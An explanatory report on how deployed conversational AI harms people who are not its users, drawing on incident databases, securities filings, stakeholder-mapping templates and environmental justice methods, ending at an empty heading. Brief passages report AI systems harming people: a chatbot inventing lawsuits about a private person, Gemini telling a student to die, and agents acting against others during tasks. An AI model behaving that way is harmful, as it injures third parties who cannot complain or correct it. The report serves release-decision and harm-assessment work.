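# Accounting for non-users harmed by deployed conversational AI systems

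## Who is harmed without using the system, and what the incident record shows

Conversational AI systems, of which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known, answer people in ordinary language by text or voice. Many can now also make and alter pictures, search the web and, when a user sets one to work as an agent, send messages and fill in forms without asking for approval at each step. All of these uses can help the user, but they can also harm other people, including some who have never used the system.

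A non-user is someone who is affected by a conversational AI system but is not operating it in the case at hand. Developers hear often from their users but rarely from non-users, which makes it hard to take non-users into account when deciding whether to release a system. Product design, environmental policy, human rights law and other fields offer methods for doing so, but a developer first needs to know who the non-users are and what has happened to them so far.

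### Three routes to a non-user

A person is *discussed* when the system makes statements about them. For example, a user asks a chatbot about a new landlord, and the chatbot describes a lawsuit that nobody filed. A person is *impersonated* when the system imitates or depicts them by face, voice or name. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, cite a 2023 case in which high-school students made a racist fake video of a school principal. A person is *targeted* when a user turns the system against them, or when an agent acts against them during a task. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) gives the example of a $25.6 million scam that AI systems helped carry out.

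A single incident can harm non-users by more than one route. Several companies in Li and colleagues' collection lost money to fraudsters who had faked one of the company's own executives. The fraudsters impersonate the executive and target the company, and these two victims need quite different protection.

*AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), a study of systems that imitate people, uses "target" for the person imitated (not the victim of a scam), "interactor" for whoever deals directly with the imitation, "spectator" for someone who only watches, and "operator" for those who build or run the system. These distinctions help show that an employee who takes a call from a fake executive is a non-user despite talking to an AI system, because someone else is running it and the employee doesn't know it is there.

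Whether someone is a non-user depends on the case. A person who drafts letters with a chatbot is still a non-user when a former partner has the same chatbot write threats to them. One event can also harm both users and non-users. *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, a set of conference slides by Li and Bickersteth, describes a Colorado Springs attorney who filed a motion citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The attorney faced legal repercussions, and the client, who had not used ChatGPT, had the motion denied.

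### What a release decision is

A release decision is a developer's choice about whether, when, to whom and with which safeguards to offer a model or a new feature. The model is the trained system, and a feature is something the developer builds on top of it, such as picture editing, a voice mode or permission to send email. A new feature can create new ways to harm non-users even if the model stays the same. For example, users of the chatbot Grok reportedly had it turn photos of real people into sexual images, a case the AI Incident Database dates to December 2025.

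Access usually widens in stages, from staff to invited testers, then perhaps to paying customers, and then to everybody. A developer may also sell access to other companies that build their own products on the model, or publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) so that anyone can run a copy. Publishing the weights is very hard to undo. In the cases where Li and colleagues could identify the tool that produced a fake nude image, the tool ran on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion.

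As safeguards, developers train the model to refuse certain requests, scan inputs and outputs with filters, limit new accounts, and monitor the system after launch. Testers also write up their findings, and someone who can hold the release reads them.

The technical report *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on a family of models with published weights, includes a review of this kind that considers harm to a non-user. The developers tested their release candidates for the case in which a user looks up a real private person and gets back partly false, damaging information. The candidates almost always rejected the suggestion of a nonexistent lawsuit, except in the one tested language with little available training text. The developers decided not to block the release, reasoning that the candidates did better than other commonly used open-weight models. That comparison does not help a person defamed in that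 language. But the report records the threat, the result and the reason for the decision, so an outsider can challenge them.

### Why non-users drop out of it

Very little in this process brings in non-users by itself. Users who get a bad answer can press a thumbs-down button, write to customer support or cancel their subscription, and developers watch closely when users leave for another product. Users also accept terms of service, which, though flawed, tell them what the company promises. Non-users, such as a person the chatbot has slandered in somebody else's conversation, have no button to press or product to leave, and the company makes them no such promises.

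Many non-users also never find out that they were harmed, and others find out late. Someone shown in a fake picture may hear about it from a friend months later, and someone described falsely in a private chat may be turned down for a job without learning why. Measures meant to inform the public can also fail to reach non-users. Li and colleagues point out that people who never use an AI product are unlikely to see its safety label.

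In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that a transaction places on someone who is not a party to it. The standard example is a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. The factory and its customers agree on a price that leaves out the damage to the neighbours, who had no say in it. When a chatbot's output injures a third person, the developer and user are in the same position as the factory and its customers.

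Malicious use is worse than the factory's pollution in one respect, because a user who sets out to defraud or humiliate someone wants the harm. Smoke is a by-product, and the factory's customers would be as happy without it. Li and colleagues observe that in malicious use the apparent benefit to the user "amounts to intentional harm to other parties". A developer who is guided by user satisfaction will then get the wrong signal, because a person who wanted a fake nude rates the refusal as a failure.

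Securities filings offer some evidence of how far these costs stay outside the company. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so a harm to an outsider belongs in the filing only if it may cost the company money. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared recorded AI incidents with the filings of the companies that had provided or deployed the system. For 1,901 incidents, filings were available from both before and after the incident. In 950 of these cases, half of the total, the company had not named that type of risk in either filing. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

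In their filings, companies failed to name the risk type in 33% of system failures, such as errors and security holes, which tend to hurt the company as well. The figure was 98% for harms to society at large, such as disinformation or damage to the supply of reliable news. Two incidents at Alphabet, Google's parent company, in November 2024 show the difference. In one, the Gemini chatbot told a user, a student, to die, and Alphabet's filings covered that type of risk both before and after. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic by 60–80% to independent Turkish news outlets, which were not users in any relevant sense, and the filings did not cover that type of risk.

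Fraud is an especially informative case of harm to non-users. Companies had left it out in 42% of fraud incidents, although one would expect it to worry investors. Allmendinger and colleagues explain that in most of these incidents a user or third party misused the system, so the loss fell on the scam's victims and rarely reached the company, partly because the law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post.

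This study counts harm to users too, so "half" is not a figure for non-users. It shows what companies told investors, which may differ from what they knew. It also leaves out companies that had no filings to compare, including OpenAI, which accounts for more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. The share of incidents whose risk type the companies never named fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. The filings now cover risks of discrimination and privacy violation to a fair extent, and people who suffer those harms can complain, sue or claim compensation. Harms to society at large still go almost entirely unnamed (99% before 2024, 96% since). An externality of this sort can therefore shrink, but it seems to shrink where the injured person has some way to make the company pay.

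### What 499 incidents show

Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University give the most direct answer to how much of the recorded harm falls on non-users. They used two public databases, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC). Members of the public submit cases to both, mostly from press reports, and editors review them. The researchers left out the incident monitor of the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) because it is compiled by software and defines an incident more broadly. They went through the two databases by hand and found 499 incidents in which generative AI (AI that produces new text, images, audio or video) was at fault.

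Two authors coded every incident by hand. They recorded the kind of output the system produced, who was harmed (up to two parties), the kind of harm (up to two), and which failures contributed (as many as applied). They trained together on a random tenth of the cases, coded the rest separately, and met periodically to settle every disagreement. When a report left it unclear whether anyone had been harmed, they assumed the worst case. In one entry, a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down; the coders treated the advice as wrong, though nobody knows whether it was. Some of the 499 therefore involve possible rather than confirmed harm.

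The central distinction is between *interacting* stakeholders, who deal with the system directly and intentionally, and *non-interacting* stakeholders, who do not. Interacting stakeholders include individual users, organisations that use the system, and its developers. Non-interacting stakeholders include other individuals, other organisations, communities such as visual artists, and society as a whole. The non-users in a release decision are only the individuals in this second group.

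Most of the incidents harmed non-interacting stakeholders, though the paper shows this only in a chart and gives no percentage. The largest category, autonomy harms, consists mainly of impersonation and the loss of rights over one's work or likeness. It appeared 178 times, and in all but one case the victim was a person or organisation other than the user. Only reputational harms tended to fall on interacting stakeholders.

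The paper does not sort its cases into discussed, impersonated and targeted people, but its codes allow a rough match.

| What Li and colleagues coded | Count | Share of 499 incidents | Closest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use (a cause) | 198 | 40% | Impersonated and targeted |
| Impersonation or identity theft | 108 | 22% | Impersonated |
| Financial or earnings loss | 52 | 10% | Mostly targeted |
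| Sexualization | 46 | 9% | Impersonated |
| Defamation, libel or slander | 22 | 4% | Discussed, sometimes impersonated |
| Harassment, abuse or intimidation | 12 | 2% | Targeted |

The rows overlap because one incident could involve two harms and several causes. Malicious use, in which someone uses the system to hurt others, was the most common cause. Use-related failures, which also include problems such as passing off AI output as human work, totaled 301. Development and evaluation failures totaled 118, and 56 incidents involved hallucination, in which the system confidently states something false.

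This split matters for release decisions because non-interacting people were harmed mostly by what users did with the system, while hallucination was the most frequent cause of harm to interacting people. Li and colleagues conclude that tests of a model's capabilities mostly address harms to interacting stakeholders. They argue that protecting the others requires evaluating how people use the system, though they expect that this probably won't be enough. A lab could score well on every accuracy benchmark and still learn very little about the risk to non-interacting people, such as the person in the fake video.

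### A study that found the reverse

An earlier study, *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents*, found the opposite about who was harmed and whether the harm was malicious. Velázquez and colleagues (2024) examined 639 incident reports using similar questions about what the harm was, where it arose and who suffered it. According to Li and colleagues, the vast majority of those incidents harmed the person directly interacting with the system, and most of the harms were not malicious. Both studies found that autonomy harms were the most frequent kind.

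Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the technology, since Velázquez and colleagues covered all kinds of AI, while the 499 incidents involve only generative AI. Older systems that sort, score or steer mostly harm the people who deal with them directly. Generative systems produce content that can spread, and users can direct it at other people. A study of 35 incidents involving speech generators by Hutiri and colleagues (2024) supports this reading, as most of the harms fell on people who had not dealt with the generator themselves.

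The explanation is plausible, but the comparison is imperfect because Velázquez and colleagues had language models classify their incidents, while Li and Bickersteth classified theirs by reading them. Different definitions of "interacting" may also explain part of the gap. Li and colleagues require that a person deal with the system *intentionally*, so a passer-by misidentified by a face-recognition camera counts as non-interacting, but would count as interacting under a looser definition. Nobody seems to have classified both sets of incidents with one codebook, which would show how much of the gap is real.

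The study of generative AI is the closer fit for a developer of conversational systems, though not a perfect one. Of its 499 incidents, 219 involved systems that produce text, and the rest involved images (93), video (76), audio (49) or a mixture (62). Malicious use was the leading cause for every type of output except text, where hallucination was prevalent. Many of the worst cases therefore come from face-swapping or voice-cloning tools that don't hold conversations. The 40% share of malicious use is probably too high for a chatbot that only writes, but most of the catalogue applies to one that can also edit photographs and speak in a chosen voice.

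### Newer counts, and what they cannot tell a lab

The number of recorded incidents has grown since. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database (AIID) held 5,499 reports describing 1,366 separate incidents as of March 2026. A single incident can draw many reports, and people sometimes confuse the two counts. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analysed data containing 1,498 incidents as of June 10. The largest group was "malicious actors", with 567 incidents (38%).

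MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify the incidents in the AIID. In an earlier version of the tracker, malicious actors accounted for 35% of all incidents but 57% of those reported in 2025, and 329 of the 426 incidents in that group were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The targets of AI-enabled attacks are nearly always non-users, so reported incidents increasingly involve the people most easily overlooked in release decisions.

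Other totals are far larger. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, of which 6,129 came from the OECD's monitor. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) found 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the same monitor. Much of the difference comes from how the monitor collects incidents. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that it draws on a feed of more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those on the same event. The two databases also define their entries differently. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AIID includes alleged harms and near misses, while the OECD separates incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, in which it plausibly could.

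None of this replaces the hand coding of the 499. Allmendinger and colleagues, for instance, label each victim as an individual, a group, an organisation, society or nature, but do not record whether an individual victim was using the system.

All these sources depend heavily on what the press covers and who submits it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* reports that 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions to the AIID came from just 123 named contributors. Li and colleagues suspect that sensational and easily understood cases, such as deepfakes, are over-reported. Among non-users, this bias probably favours cases like a faked celebrity over cases like a false answer about a private person, given to one employer in one chat. The false answer doesn't make the news, and the person concerned may never know to complain. The 22 defamation cases in the table are weak evidence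 that defamation is rare, since incident databases are least able to capture harm to discussed non-users.

Both databases that Li and colleagues used also tend to omit harms that build up over months or years, such as the declining value of human artists' work, because they define an incident as a single event. Li and colleagues point out that some of these cumulative harms, including addiction and the loss of critical thinking, may fall largely on users, so counting them could shift the balance back toward users.

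Tools that do not converse also appear outside the 499. The most common purpose of the systems in MIT's tracker is generating deepfake video, so a lab that uses the tracker to predict harms from its text assistant will focus on the wrong risks.

For anyone deciding on a release, the most serious gap in the incident record is the lack of a denominator. An incident count includes the cases that came to light, but not the total number of conversations, images or agent tasks. *The Watchtower Imperative* takes the rising count as a sign that deployment is outrunning safety work. That may well be true, but reported incidents would also rise if each use had become safer while the number of uses grew faster, or if reporters had become more interested. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the AIID is modeled on aviation's incident reporting and intended for product managers, risk officers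 and engineers. In aviation, however, the number of flights is known. Epidemiologists often have to work without such a figure, and Time reports that the researcher Simon Mylius is working with the AIID on a way to interpret incident data that borrows from disease surveillance.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* treats even a database that overcounts some incidents as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, because so many harms go unreported. A lower bound is enough to show that a kind of harm happens, and to put the people who suffer it on a developer's list. The developer has to test a particular system to measure how often it would cause that harm.

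## Listing the people a release can reach

Stakeholder mapping is a procedure for listing everyone a project affects and describing their interests, power and exposure. Managers began using it in the 1980s to plan around unions, suppliers and regulators, and software designers later adapted it. For a release decision, the team follows six steps: it defines the system's boundary, lists the affected groups, traces how the system reaches each one, records their interests and exposure, ranks the groups, and names someone who can speak for each.

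As an invented example, suppose a lab runs an assistant with 10 million monthly users and is about to add photo editing. A user will upload a picture and type what the assistant should change, such as "take out the car" or "put him in a suit". If a fifth of the users each edit five pictures a month, and 40% of those pictures show somebody else, the editor will handle four million pictures of other people every month. Most of the edits will be harmless, such as improving the light or removing a stranger from a beach, but the list should show who could suffer from the rest.

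### Where the system ends

The list should include people affected outside the app. An altered photograph, for example, usually does its damage after the user has downloaded it and posted it somewhere else, such as a school group chat, so the list needs to cover the people who see the picture and those who act on it. Counting only what happens inside the app would produce a list of users and hardly anybody else.

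*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), the final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, says that an organisation may assess a whole system or a single component that users can operate. It also warns that changing one component can alter the whole system's impact on various parties. In the case of the photo editor, if the assistant can already search the web, it may be able to fetch a picture of a named person, and a user who wants to alter that person's face no longer needs a photograph. The team should therefore count web search as part of the system wherever it supplies images to the editor.

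The team should also write down whom it left out and why, so that a reviewer can challenge the reasons. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) describes an imaginary hospital system that predicts how long patients will stay, so that staff can allocate beds. The team in the example leaves out past patients because the hospital has anonymised their data and the live system cannot affect them. The photo-editing team might leave out the people whose pictures trained the model on the ground that the lab assessed their position before training, but this reason holds only if the lab did so.

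### Who belongs on the list

R. Edward Freeman gave the best-known definition of a stakeholder in *Strategic Management* (1984): a person or group that can affect whether a corporation achieves its purpose, or is affected when it does. Non-users qualify because being affected is enough. However, Freeman was writing for senior managers and mainly had in mind groups that could affect the firm or respond when it affected them, such as unions that can strike or suppliers that can stop delivering. A teenager whose classmate has used an AI system to alter her photograph can do very little to the lab that built it, and probably doesn't know which lab that was.

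Value sensitive design, which the computer scientist Batya Friedman and colleagues developed from the 1990s on, requires designers to list indirect stakeholders, who are affected by a system without using it, alongside the direct stakeholders who use it. A group counts even if it has no way to respond. Designers then ask what both groups value before settling the design. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that helps physicians take clinical notes. The patient doesn't use the system, but an error in the notes can change the patient's treatment. Families, caregivers, insurers and hospital administrators are also indirect stakeholders.

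The example also shows how quickly such a list grows. Ziems and colleagues concede that listing every indirect stakeholder "can seem like an intractable problem", and they know of no formula for deciding whom to put first. Value sensitive design gets non-users onto the list, but a team still has to work out how to find the groups it hasn't thought of and when to stop looking.

### What the working templates ask

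Microsoft's guide accompanies the company's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022), a form that product teams fill in. A team first lists the system's intended uses, which are the uses it is designing and testing for. For each one, it then completes a table of stakeholders, benefits and harms, using ten prompts. Six prompts cover direct stakeholders: end users, people whom the system evaluates or makes predictions about, overseers, owners, builders and malicious actors. The other four cover indirect stakeholders: bystanders, "associated parties" such as family members, communities, and regulators together with civil society organisations.

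Microsoft tells teams to try to find at least one stakeholder per prompt, to be as specific as possible, and to group stakeholders with very similar roles. An answer that does this is roughly sufficient. The Microsoft template requires at least that the project manager verify that the assessment is complete and that reviewers confirm that people with different expertise worked on it. It doesn't require anyone from a listed group to see the assessment. Teams revisit the form at least once a year, whenever they add an intended use, and before each new release stage, so the photo editor would trigger a new assessment.

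The order of the questions makes it easy to miss non-users. The stakeholder table starts from intended uses, which for a photo editor don't include making fake nudes of a classmate. A later question covers how misuse could hurt "each stakeholder", but the team has already drawn up its list by then. The prompt for malicious actors adds the attacker to that list but not the victim. A careful team will think of the victim anyway, though nothing in the form directs it to. Going through the ten prompts a second time, starting from each foreseeable misuse, would fix this with little extra work.

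Two other questions in the form don't reliably identify the people who could be harmed. For systems that generate or manipulate images, the team must state who will "use or be exposed to the system". This covers people who look at a fake picture, but not necessarily the person in it. The form defines bystanders as those "in the vicinity of the deployed system", which works for a camera in a shop but means very little for an online image editor. Microsoft's *Harms Modeling*, a separate exercise, has a category for marginalized populations that includes children and older adults, so a team using it would be more likely to consider teenagers.

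ISO/IEC 42005 gives non-users a clearer place. Its published text has separate headings for "directly affected interested parties" and "other relevant interested parties". The final draft defines an interested party as anyone who can affect a decision, be affected by it, or "perceive itself to be affected". By that definition, a person who wrongly believes that a fake picture came from this editor still belongs on the list. This is sensible, because that person will need an answer. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI in general. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), it names the AI "subject" as a role alongside the provider, producer, customer, partner and relevant authority.

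Under the draft's definition, "reasonably foreseeable misuse" must result from the readily predictable behaviour of *intended users*. A jealous former partner with an ordinary account counts as one, since the lab intends the editor for the general public. So does a twelve-year-old who alters a classmate's picture, because a note to the definition covers all types of users and mentions children. A fraud ring using stolen accounts is a less certain case, since the lab never meant to serve it. The draft's examples of parties who can contribute to an assessment are research and development, marketing and sales, security and operations, legal personnel and labour representatives. None of them would obviously represent a person in a photograph. The law firm CMS gives a more generous reading in its *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, where a good assessment includes consulting directly and indirectly affected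 parties.

ISO/IEC 42005 leaves unclear what would count as a sufficient answer. *Impact Matters!* (2026), which sets out its own audit method, criticises the standard for naming topics without providing concrete questions. The standard is also guidance and requires no certification. A lab could write "members of the public" under "other relevant interested parties" and truthfully say that it had addressed the heading.

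The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary and broad. In its "Map" stage, organisations describe possible impacts on individuals, groups, communities, organisations and society. NIST recognises that affected people may never interact with the system, but the framework sets no minimum number of groups and no test of completeness. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) credit NIST with considering affected stakeholders, but argue that such broad categories don't capture the relationships that harm often depends on. A team also needs to know whose information the assistant is using, whose instructions it is following, and who is exposed to the result.

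A graded scale would help a team judge whether its list is complete enough. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) gives outside assessors a four-level rubric. At the first level, the team has not evaluated who benefits and who is harmed. At the second it has covered some impacts, at the third "the most consequential and likely" ones, and at the fourth all potential impacts. No team can reach the fourth level with a general-purpose assistant, because nobody can list everything people will do with it. The third level is a reasonable standard for a release, provided the team can explain how it decided what was consequential.

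### Five pathways as a checklist

A team may find it easier to start from the ways an assistant comes to involve anyone besides its user than to think of people from prompts such as "bystanders". Chen and colleagues reviewed research on these ways, published between January 2022 and September 2026. They screened 3,470 records, kept 58 studies, and found 118 distinct cases in which an assistant built around one person involved somebody else and created a risk. They sorted these cases into five pathways, which the table applies to the photo editor.

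| Pathway in Chen and colleagues | How it could happen with the photo editor | Non-users it brings in |
|---|---|---|
| Several people share an assistant | A couple share an account, and one partner finds pictures the other has edited | People shown in the shared history |
| The assistant deals with others on the user's behalf | It emails an insurer a picture of a car with a dent added | Insurers, buyers, landlords |
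| Separate users share infrastructure | A storage fault shows one user's uploads to another | People in other users' private pictures |
| A user's data contains information about others | Someone uploads a photograph from an office party | Colleagues, classmates, relatives, former partners |
| The assistant senses its surroundings | A phone camera sends a street scene to the editor | Passers-by |

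A product team is most likely to forget the shared-infrastructure row, but the risk is realistic. Chen and colleagues describe an application designed for one person on one computer that ended up on a cloud server. Two users ran separate sessions, but both sessions used a cache (a temporary data store) that did not distinguish between them.

The review's main figures understate the share of non-users. Chen and colleagues made 123 assignments of people to roles, and classed 100 of them (81%) as direct involvement and 23 (19%) as indirect. But the direct group includes 41 assignments for people who dealt with a user through messages or actions that the assistant handled, such as a customer who receives an email from someone else's assistant. These people don't operate the assistant, and counting them as non-users brings the total to 64 of 123 assignments, or 52%. The figures describe what researchers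 chose to study, and Chen and colleagues warn against reading them as estimates of how often harm occurs.

The checklist has a gap for conversational systems. Its fourth pathway covers information about non-users that comes from the user's own data and connected resources, but a chatbot that invents a lawsuit against a landlord may have received only a name from the user, and an image model may be able to draw a famous politician from a name alone. The team should therefore add a sixth question: whom can the system describe or depict without being given anything about them? The team should also go through the whole table twice, once imagining a careless user and once a hostile one, because the pathways describe how people become involved, not whether anyone means them harm.

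### Asking people, and asking a language model

A product team working through these prompts will still miss groups outside its own experience. It can bring in outsiders or have a language model propose entries. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2026) combine the two in *ECHO*. They divide the stakeholders in a field into active ones, who build or operate the system, and passive ones, who contribute nothing to it but whom it may substantially affect. They then write vignettes, which are short invented scenarios in which a particular bias affects a particular stakeholder. Human participants and a language model both judge which harms could follow, and the results go into a grid of biases against harms for each type of stakeholder. Tantalaki and colleagues tried this on disease diagnosis and hiring and found that the harms people expected from a given bias varied with the setting.

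According to earlier research, experts may consider too narrow a range of harms because their judgement is biased, while laypeople can point out everyday consequences that experts overlook. Language models sometimes identify harms that even experienced developers miss, but they lack contextual nuance and the lived experience of the people concerned.

This evidence is about listing *harms* once somebody has chosen the stakeholders. There is much less evidence on listing the stakeholders themselves. Participation is limited here because a team can only invite groups it has already thought of, and people who don't know that a system affects them won't volunteer. A language model doesn't depend on invitations and can list fifty groups in a minute. It will probably do best on people who appear often in writing about AI harm, such as politicians in deepfakes, and worst on people whose cases never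 reached the news. It will also list many plausible groups that make no difference to the release.

A team can sensibly start by having the model propose groups, then use its list to decide whom to invite, and ask those people which groups are missing. The team can then check the list against real cases, such as the impersonations and sexualized images in the Carnegie Mellon catalogue of incidents, by seeing whether the victim in each case that a photo editor could have produced fits a row. If several don't, the list needs more work. This test misses harms that the press overlooks, but it takes perhaps a few days and gives the team a count of the victims its list left out.

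### Ranking, and why powerless groups come last

A lab can't give every group equal attention, so it has to rank them. The most influential account of how companies do this is Mitchell, Agle and Wood's *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (1997). Salience is how much priority managers give a stakeholder's claims, and it depends on three attributes. *Power* is the ability to make the company do something it otherwise wouldn't. *Legitimacy* means the claim seems proper by society's standards. *Urgency* means the claim is important to the claimant and can't wait. Mitchell and colleagues predict low salience for a stakeholder with one attribute, moderate salience for two and high salience for all three.

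An elected politician shown in a fake picture made with the photo editor before a vote has legitimacy, urgency and power, because the complaint is legitimate and pressing and the politician can call a hearing or a press conference. A teenager whose altered picture is going round the school has legitimacy and urgency but no power over the lab. An adult who doesn't know that a former partner has made a fake intimate picture of them has only legitimacy, because they can't press a claim they don't know they have. These attributes predict that the lab will hear from the three people in that order, regardless of how badly each is hurt.

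The model predicts what managers will do without recommending it. Mitchell and colleagues call stakeholders who have legitimacy and urgency but lack power "dependent", because they rely on a more powerful party to take up their cause. A lab can use the model as a warning. If a group scores low on power and the editor could hurt it badly, the lab should assume that its ordinary process will neglect that group and assign someone to prevent this.

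Ziems and colleagues suggest better questions for ranking people: who has little say in design decisions, who is most likely to be harmed now or later, and who might benefit in unplanned ways. Ranking by the first question moves the unaware adult from the bottom of the list to near the top. These questions give only a rough order. A proper score needs data on exposure and vulnerability, and environmental justice assessment has better tools for that.

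### The list for the photo editor

Before filling in the table, the team needs to decide what to record about exposure. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (2025), which designs a tool to help organisations assess effects on fundamental rights, has useful categories for this. It separates the user of a system from the "AI subject". At an automated passport gate, the officer overseeing it is the user and the passenger is the subject. The assessor records whether the subject's part is active or passive, intended or unintended, and informed or uninformed, and whether the subject can check or change the output. A passenger knows about the gate, but most people in an edited photograph are passive and uninformed and can't change the result, so the table has a column for whether they would find out.

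| Group | How the editor reaches them | What they could lose | Would they find out? | Who could speak for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers with photographs online | A classmate uploads a picture from a social media account | Safety and standing at school, through sexual or humiliating images | Usually, after others have seen it | A child-protection organisation |
| Adults with few photographs online | A former partner or colleague uploads a private picture | Privacy, a job, or a custody case that turns on false evidence | Perhaps never | A domestic-abuse organisation |
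| Elected politicians | Anyone uploads a press photograph | Votes and reputation, through invented scenes; dignity, through sexual images | Quickly, if the picture spreads | Their own staff |
| People who accept pictures as proof | A user sends a faked receipt, identity card or damaged product | Money | Sometimes, after paying | A fraud-prevention body |
| Passers-by in users' pictures | A user edits a street scene | Usually little; more if it places them at a clinic or a protest | Almost never | A privacy organisation |
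| People in stored pictures | Another person on the account, or a fault, exposes the picture | Privacy | Rarely | A privacy organisation |

Adults with few photographs online deserve their own row because they are easily mistaken for safe. Older face-swapping tools often required many pictures of the same person, but an editor that works on whatever the user uploads requires only one, such as a picture a former partner already has. Having few pictures online may even increase the harm, since friends and employers have fewer genuine ones to compare with the fake.

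The politicians' row probably needs splitting. A member of a national parliament has a press office and lawyers, while a town councillor may have a day job and a personal email address. The councillor attracts hostility as a politician but is nearly as powerless as a private person. The row also includes voters' interest in satire, since an editor that refuses every picture of a politician would block cartoons as well as lies. The team should record such benefits beside the harms, as Microsoft's table requires, so that it can weigh them against each other later.

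The last column lists organisations that could represent each group, but being listed does not mean that an organisation has agreed to do so. A suitable representative knows what has happened to members of the group, gains nothing from the launch, and can raise an objection with whoever has the power to delay it. Until an outside representative accepts the role, a named employee should fill it. The table does not cover how to consult the groups themselves.

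### When the list is finished

The most common mistake in such a list is to write "society", because a lab can't run a test for so broad a group or contact someone who represents it. Microsoft gives "society at large" as an example of an indirect stakeholder, and researchers use similarly broad terms. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (Bhandari, 2025) examined 20 papers on cultural bias in language technology and concluded that this literature fails to define accurately who is directly and indirectly affected. According to Bhandari's summaries, many of the papers do name affected groups, but these include "global communities", "global populations" and the 700 million speakers in Southeast Asia.

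Some harms, however, are spread thinly across many groups. If fake pictures become common, for example, people may stop believing genuine ones. The team can keep such a harm on the list by naming those who would notice it first, such as newspaper picture editors or courts that accept photographs as evidence, and by choosing something to measure, such as how long a picture editor needs to verify an image.

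A list can also be too long. Microsoft's guide encourages long lists because including more stakeholders lets a team explore more of the system's potential impact. That helps at the start, but if the team keeps adding narrower groups, whoever reads the list before launch will skim it. A rule for merging and splitting groups keeps the list short. In the hospital example, the team merges nurses and administrators because both read the predictions and allocate beds. It separates emergency patients from scheduled ones because the predictions are less accurate in emergencies and the staff are under more stress. Similarly, two groups in the photo editor's list should share a row if the lab would run the same test, apply the same safeguard and call the same organisation for both. If any of these differs, the groups need separate rows. Under this rule, wedding guests share a row with everyone else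 in a user's pictures.

Many teams have no rule for when to stop listing people, so they finish when the deadline arrives. Chen and colleagues had the same problem when they searched for studies, so they followed citations in rounds until a round turned up nothing new, which took three rounds. A lab can also work in rounds, using a different source for each, such as the ten prompts, the pathways, a language model, outside participants and the incident record. The team stops and records the date once it has used every source and a further round adds no row that would change a test, a safeguard or a contact. It reopens the list when the system changes, a new kind of user arrives, or someone who doesn't fit any row complains.

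## Finding where harm concentrates: methods from environmental justice

The photo editor's list has six groups, and a team with a few weeks before launch can't examine them all equally closely. Environmental regulators have the same problem on a larger scale. California has about 9,100 census tracts, areas with roughly equal populations, and no agency can inspect every one. Since the 1990s, regulators and community groups have developed ways to find the places where heavy pollution falls on people who are least able to cope with it. A lab can borrow some of these methods, but most start from a map, and the people on the photo editor's list don't live in one place.

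### A protest movement and its three demands

Environmental justice began as a protest movement in the United States. In 1982, residents of Warren County, a poor and mostly Black county in North Carolina, lay down in front of trucks carrying soil contaminated with toxic chemicals to a new landfill. Five years later, researchers for the United Church of Christ found that race predicted the location of commercial hazardous waste facilities better than income did. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened an environmental justice office in 1992. In 1994, President Clinton signed Executive Order 12898, which directed federal agencies to develop strategies against disproportionate health and environmental harm to low-income communities and communities of colour.

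Rakova and Dobbe (2023), in *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems*, summarise the movement's aims as three kinds of justice. *Distributive* justice means environmental risk falls fairly across communities. *Procedural* justice means people can take part in the decisions that create and manage the risk. *Recognitional* justice means decision-makers take account of the different people and experiences within an affected community. For the photo editor, recognition could mean noticing that removing a woman's headscarf from a photo may do her serious harm, even though no nudity filter would flag the edit.

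Most of the federal part of this system is gone. President Trump rescinded Executive Order 12898 on the second day of his new term, in January 2025, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *How Trump's erasure of environmental data is endangering communities of color*. Early the next month, the EPA took down EJScreen, a public mapping tool that it had offered since 2015. The tool combined measures of pollution with census data on poverty and race, according to the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative's *EPA Removes EJScreen from Its Website*. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Removed EJ Screen from Its Website*, last updated in March 2026, still lists it as removed and reports that two other EPA tools lost functions that depended on it.

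In January 2026, the EPA proposed to end faster processing and fee waivers for information requests based on an environmental justice need. It argued that without EJScreen, working out which requests qualified took too much time (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *EPA Proposed Revision to FOIA Rule*, 2026). Outside the government, the EJAnalysis project keeps copies of the data, along with software that produces similar reports. The states have kept their own tools and laws, and those of California and New Jersey are now the most useful models for a lab.

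### How a screening index works

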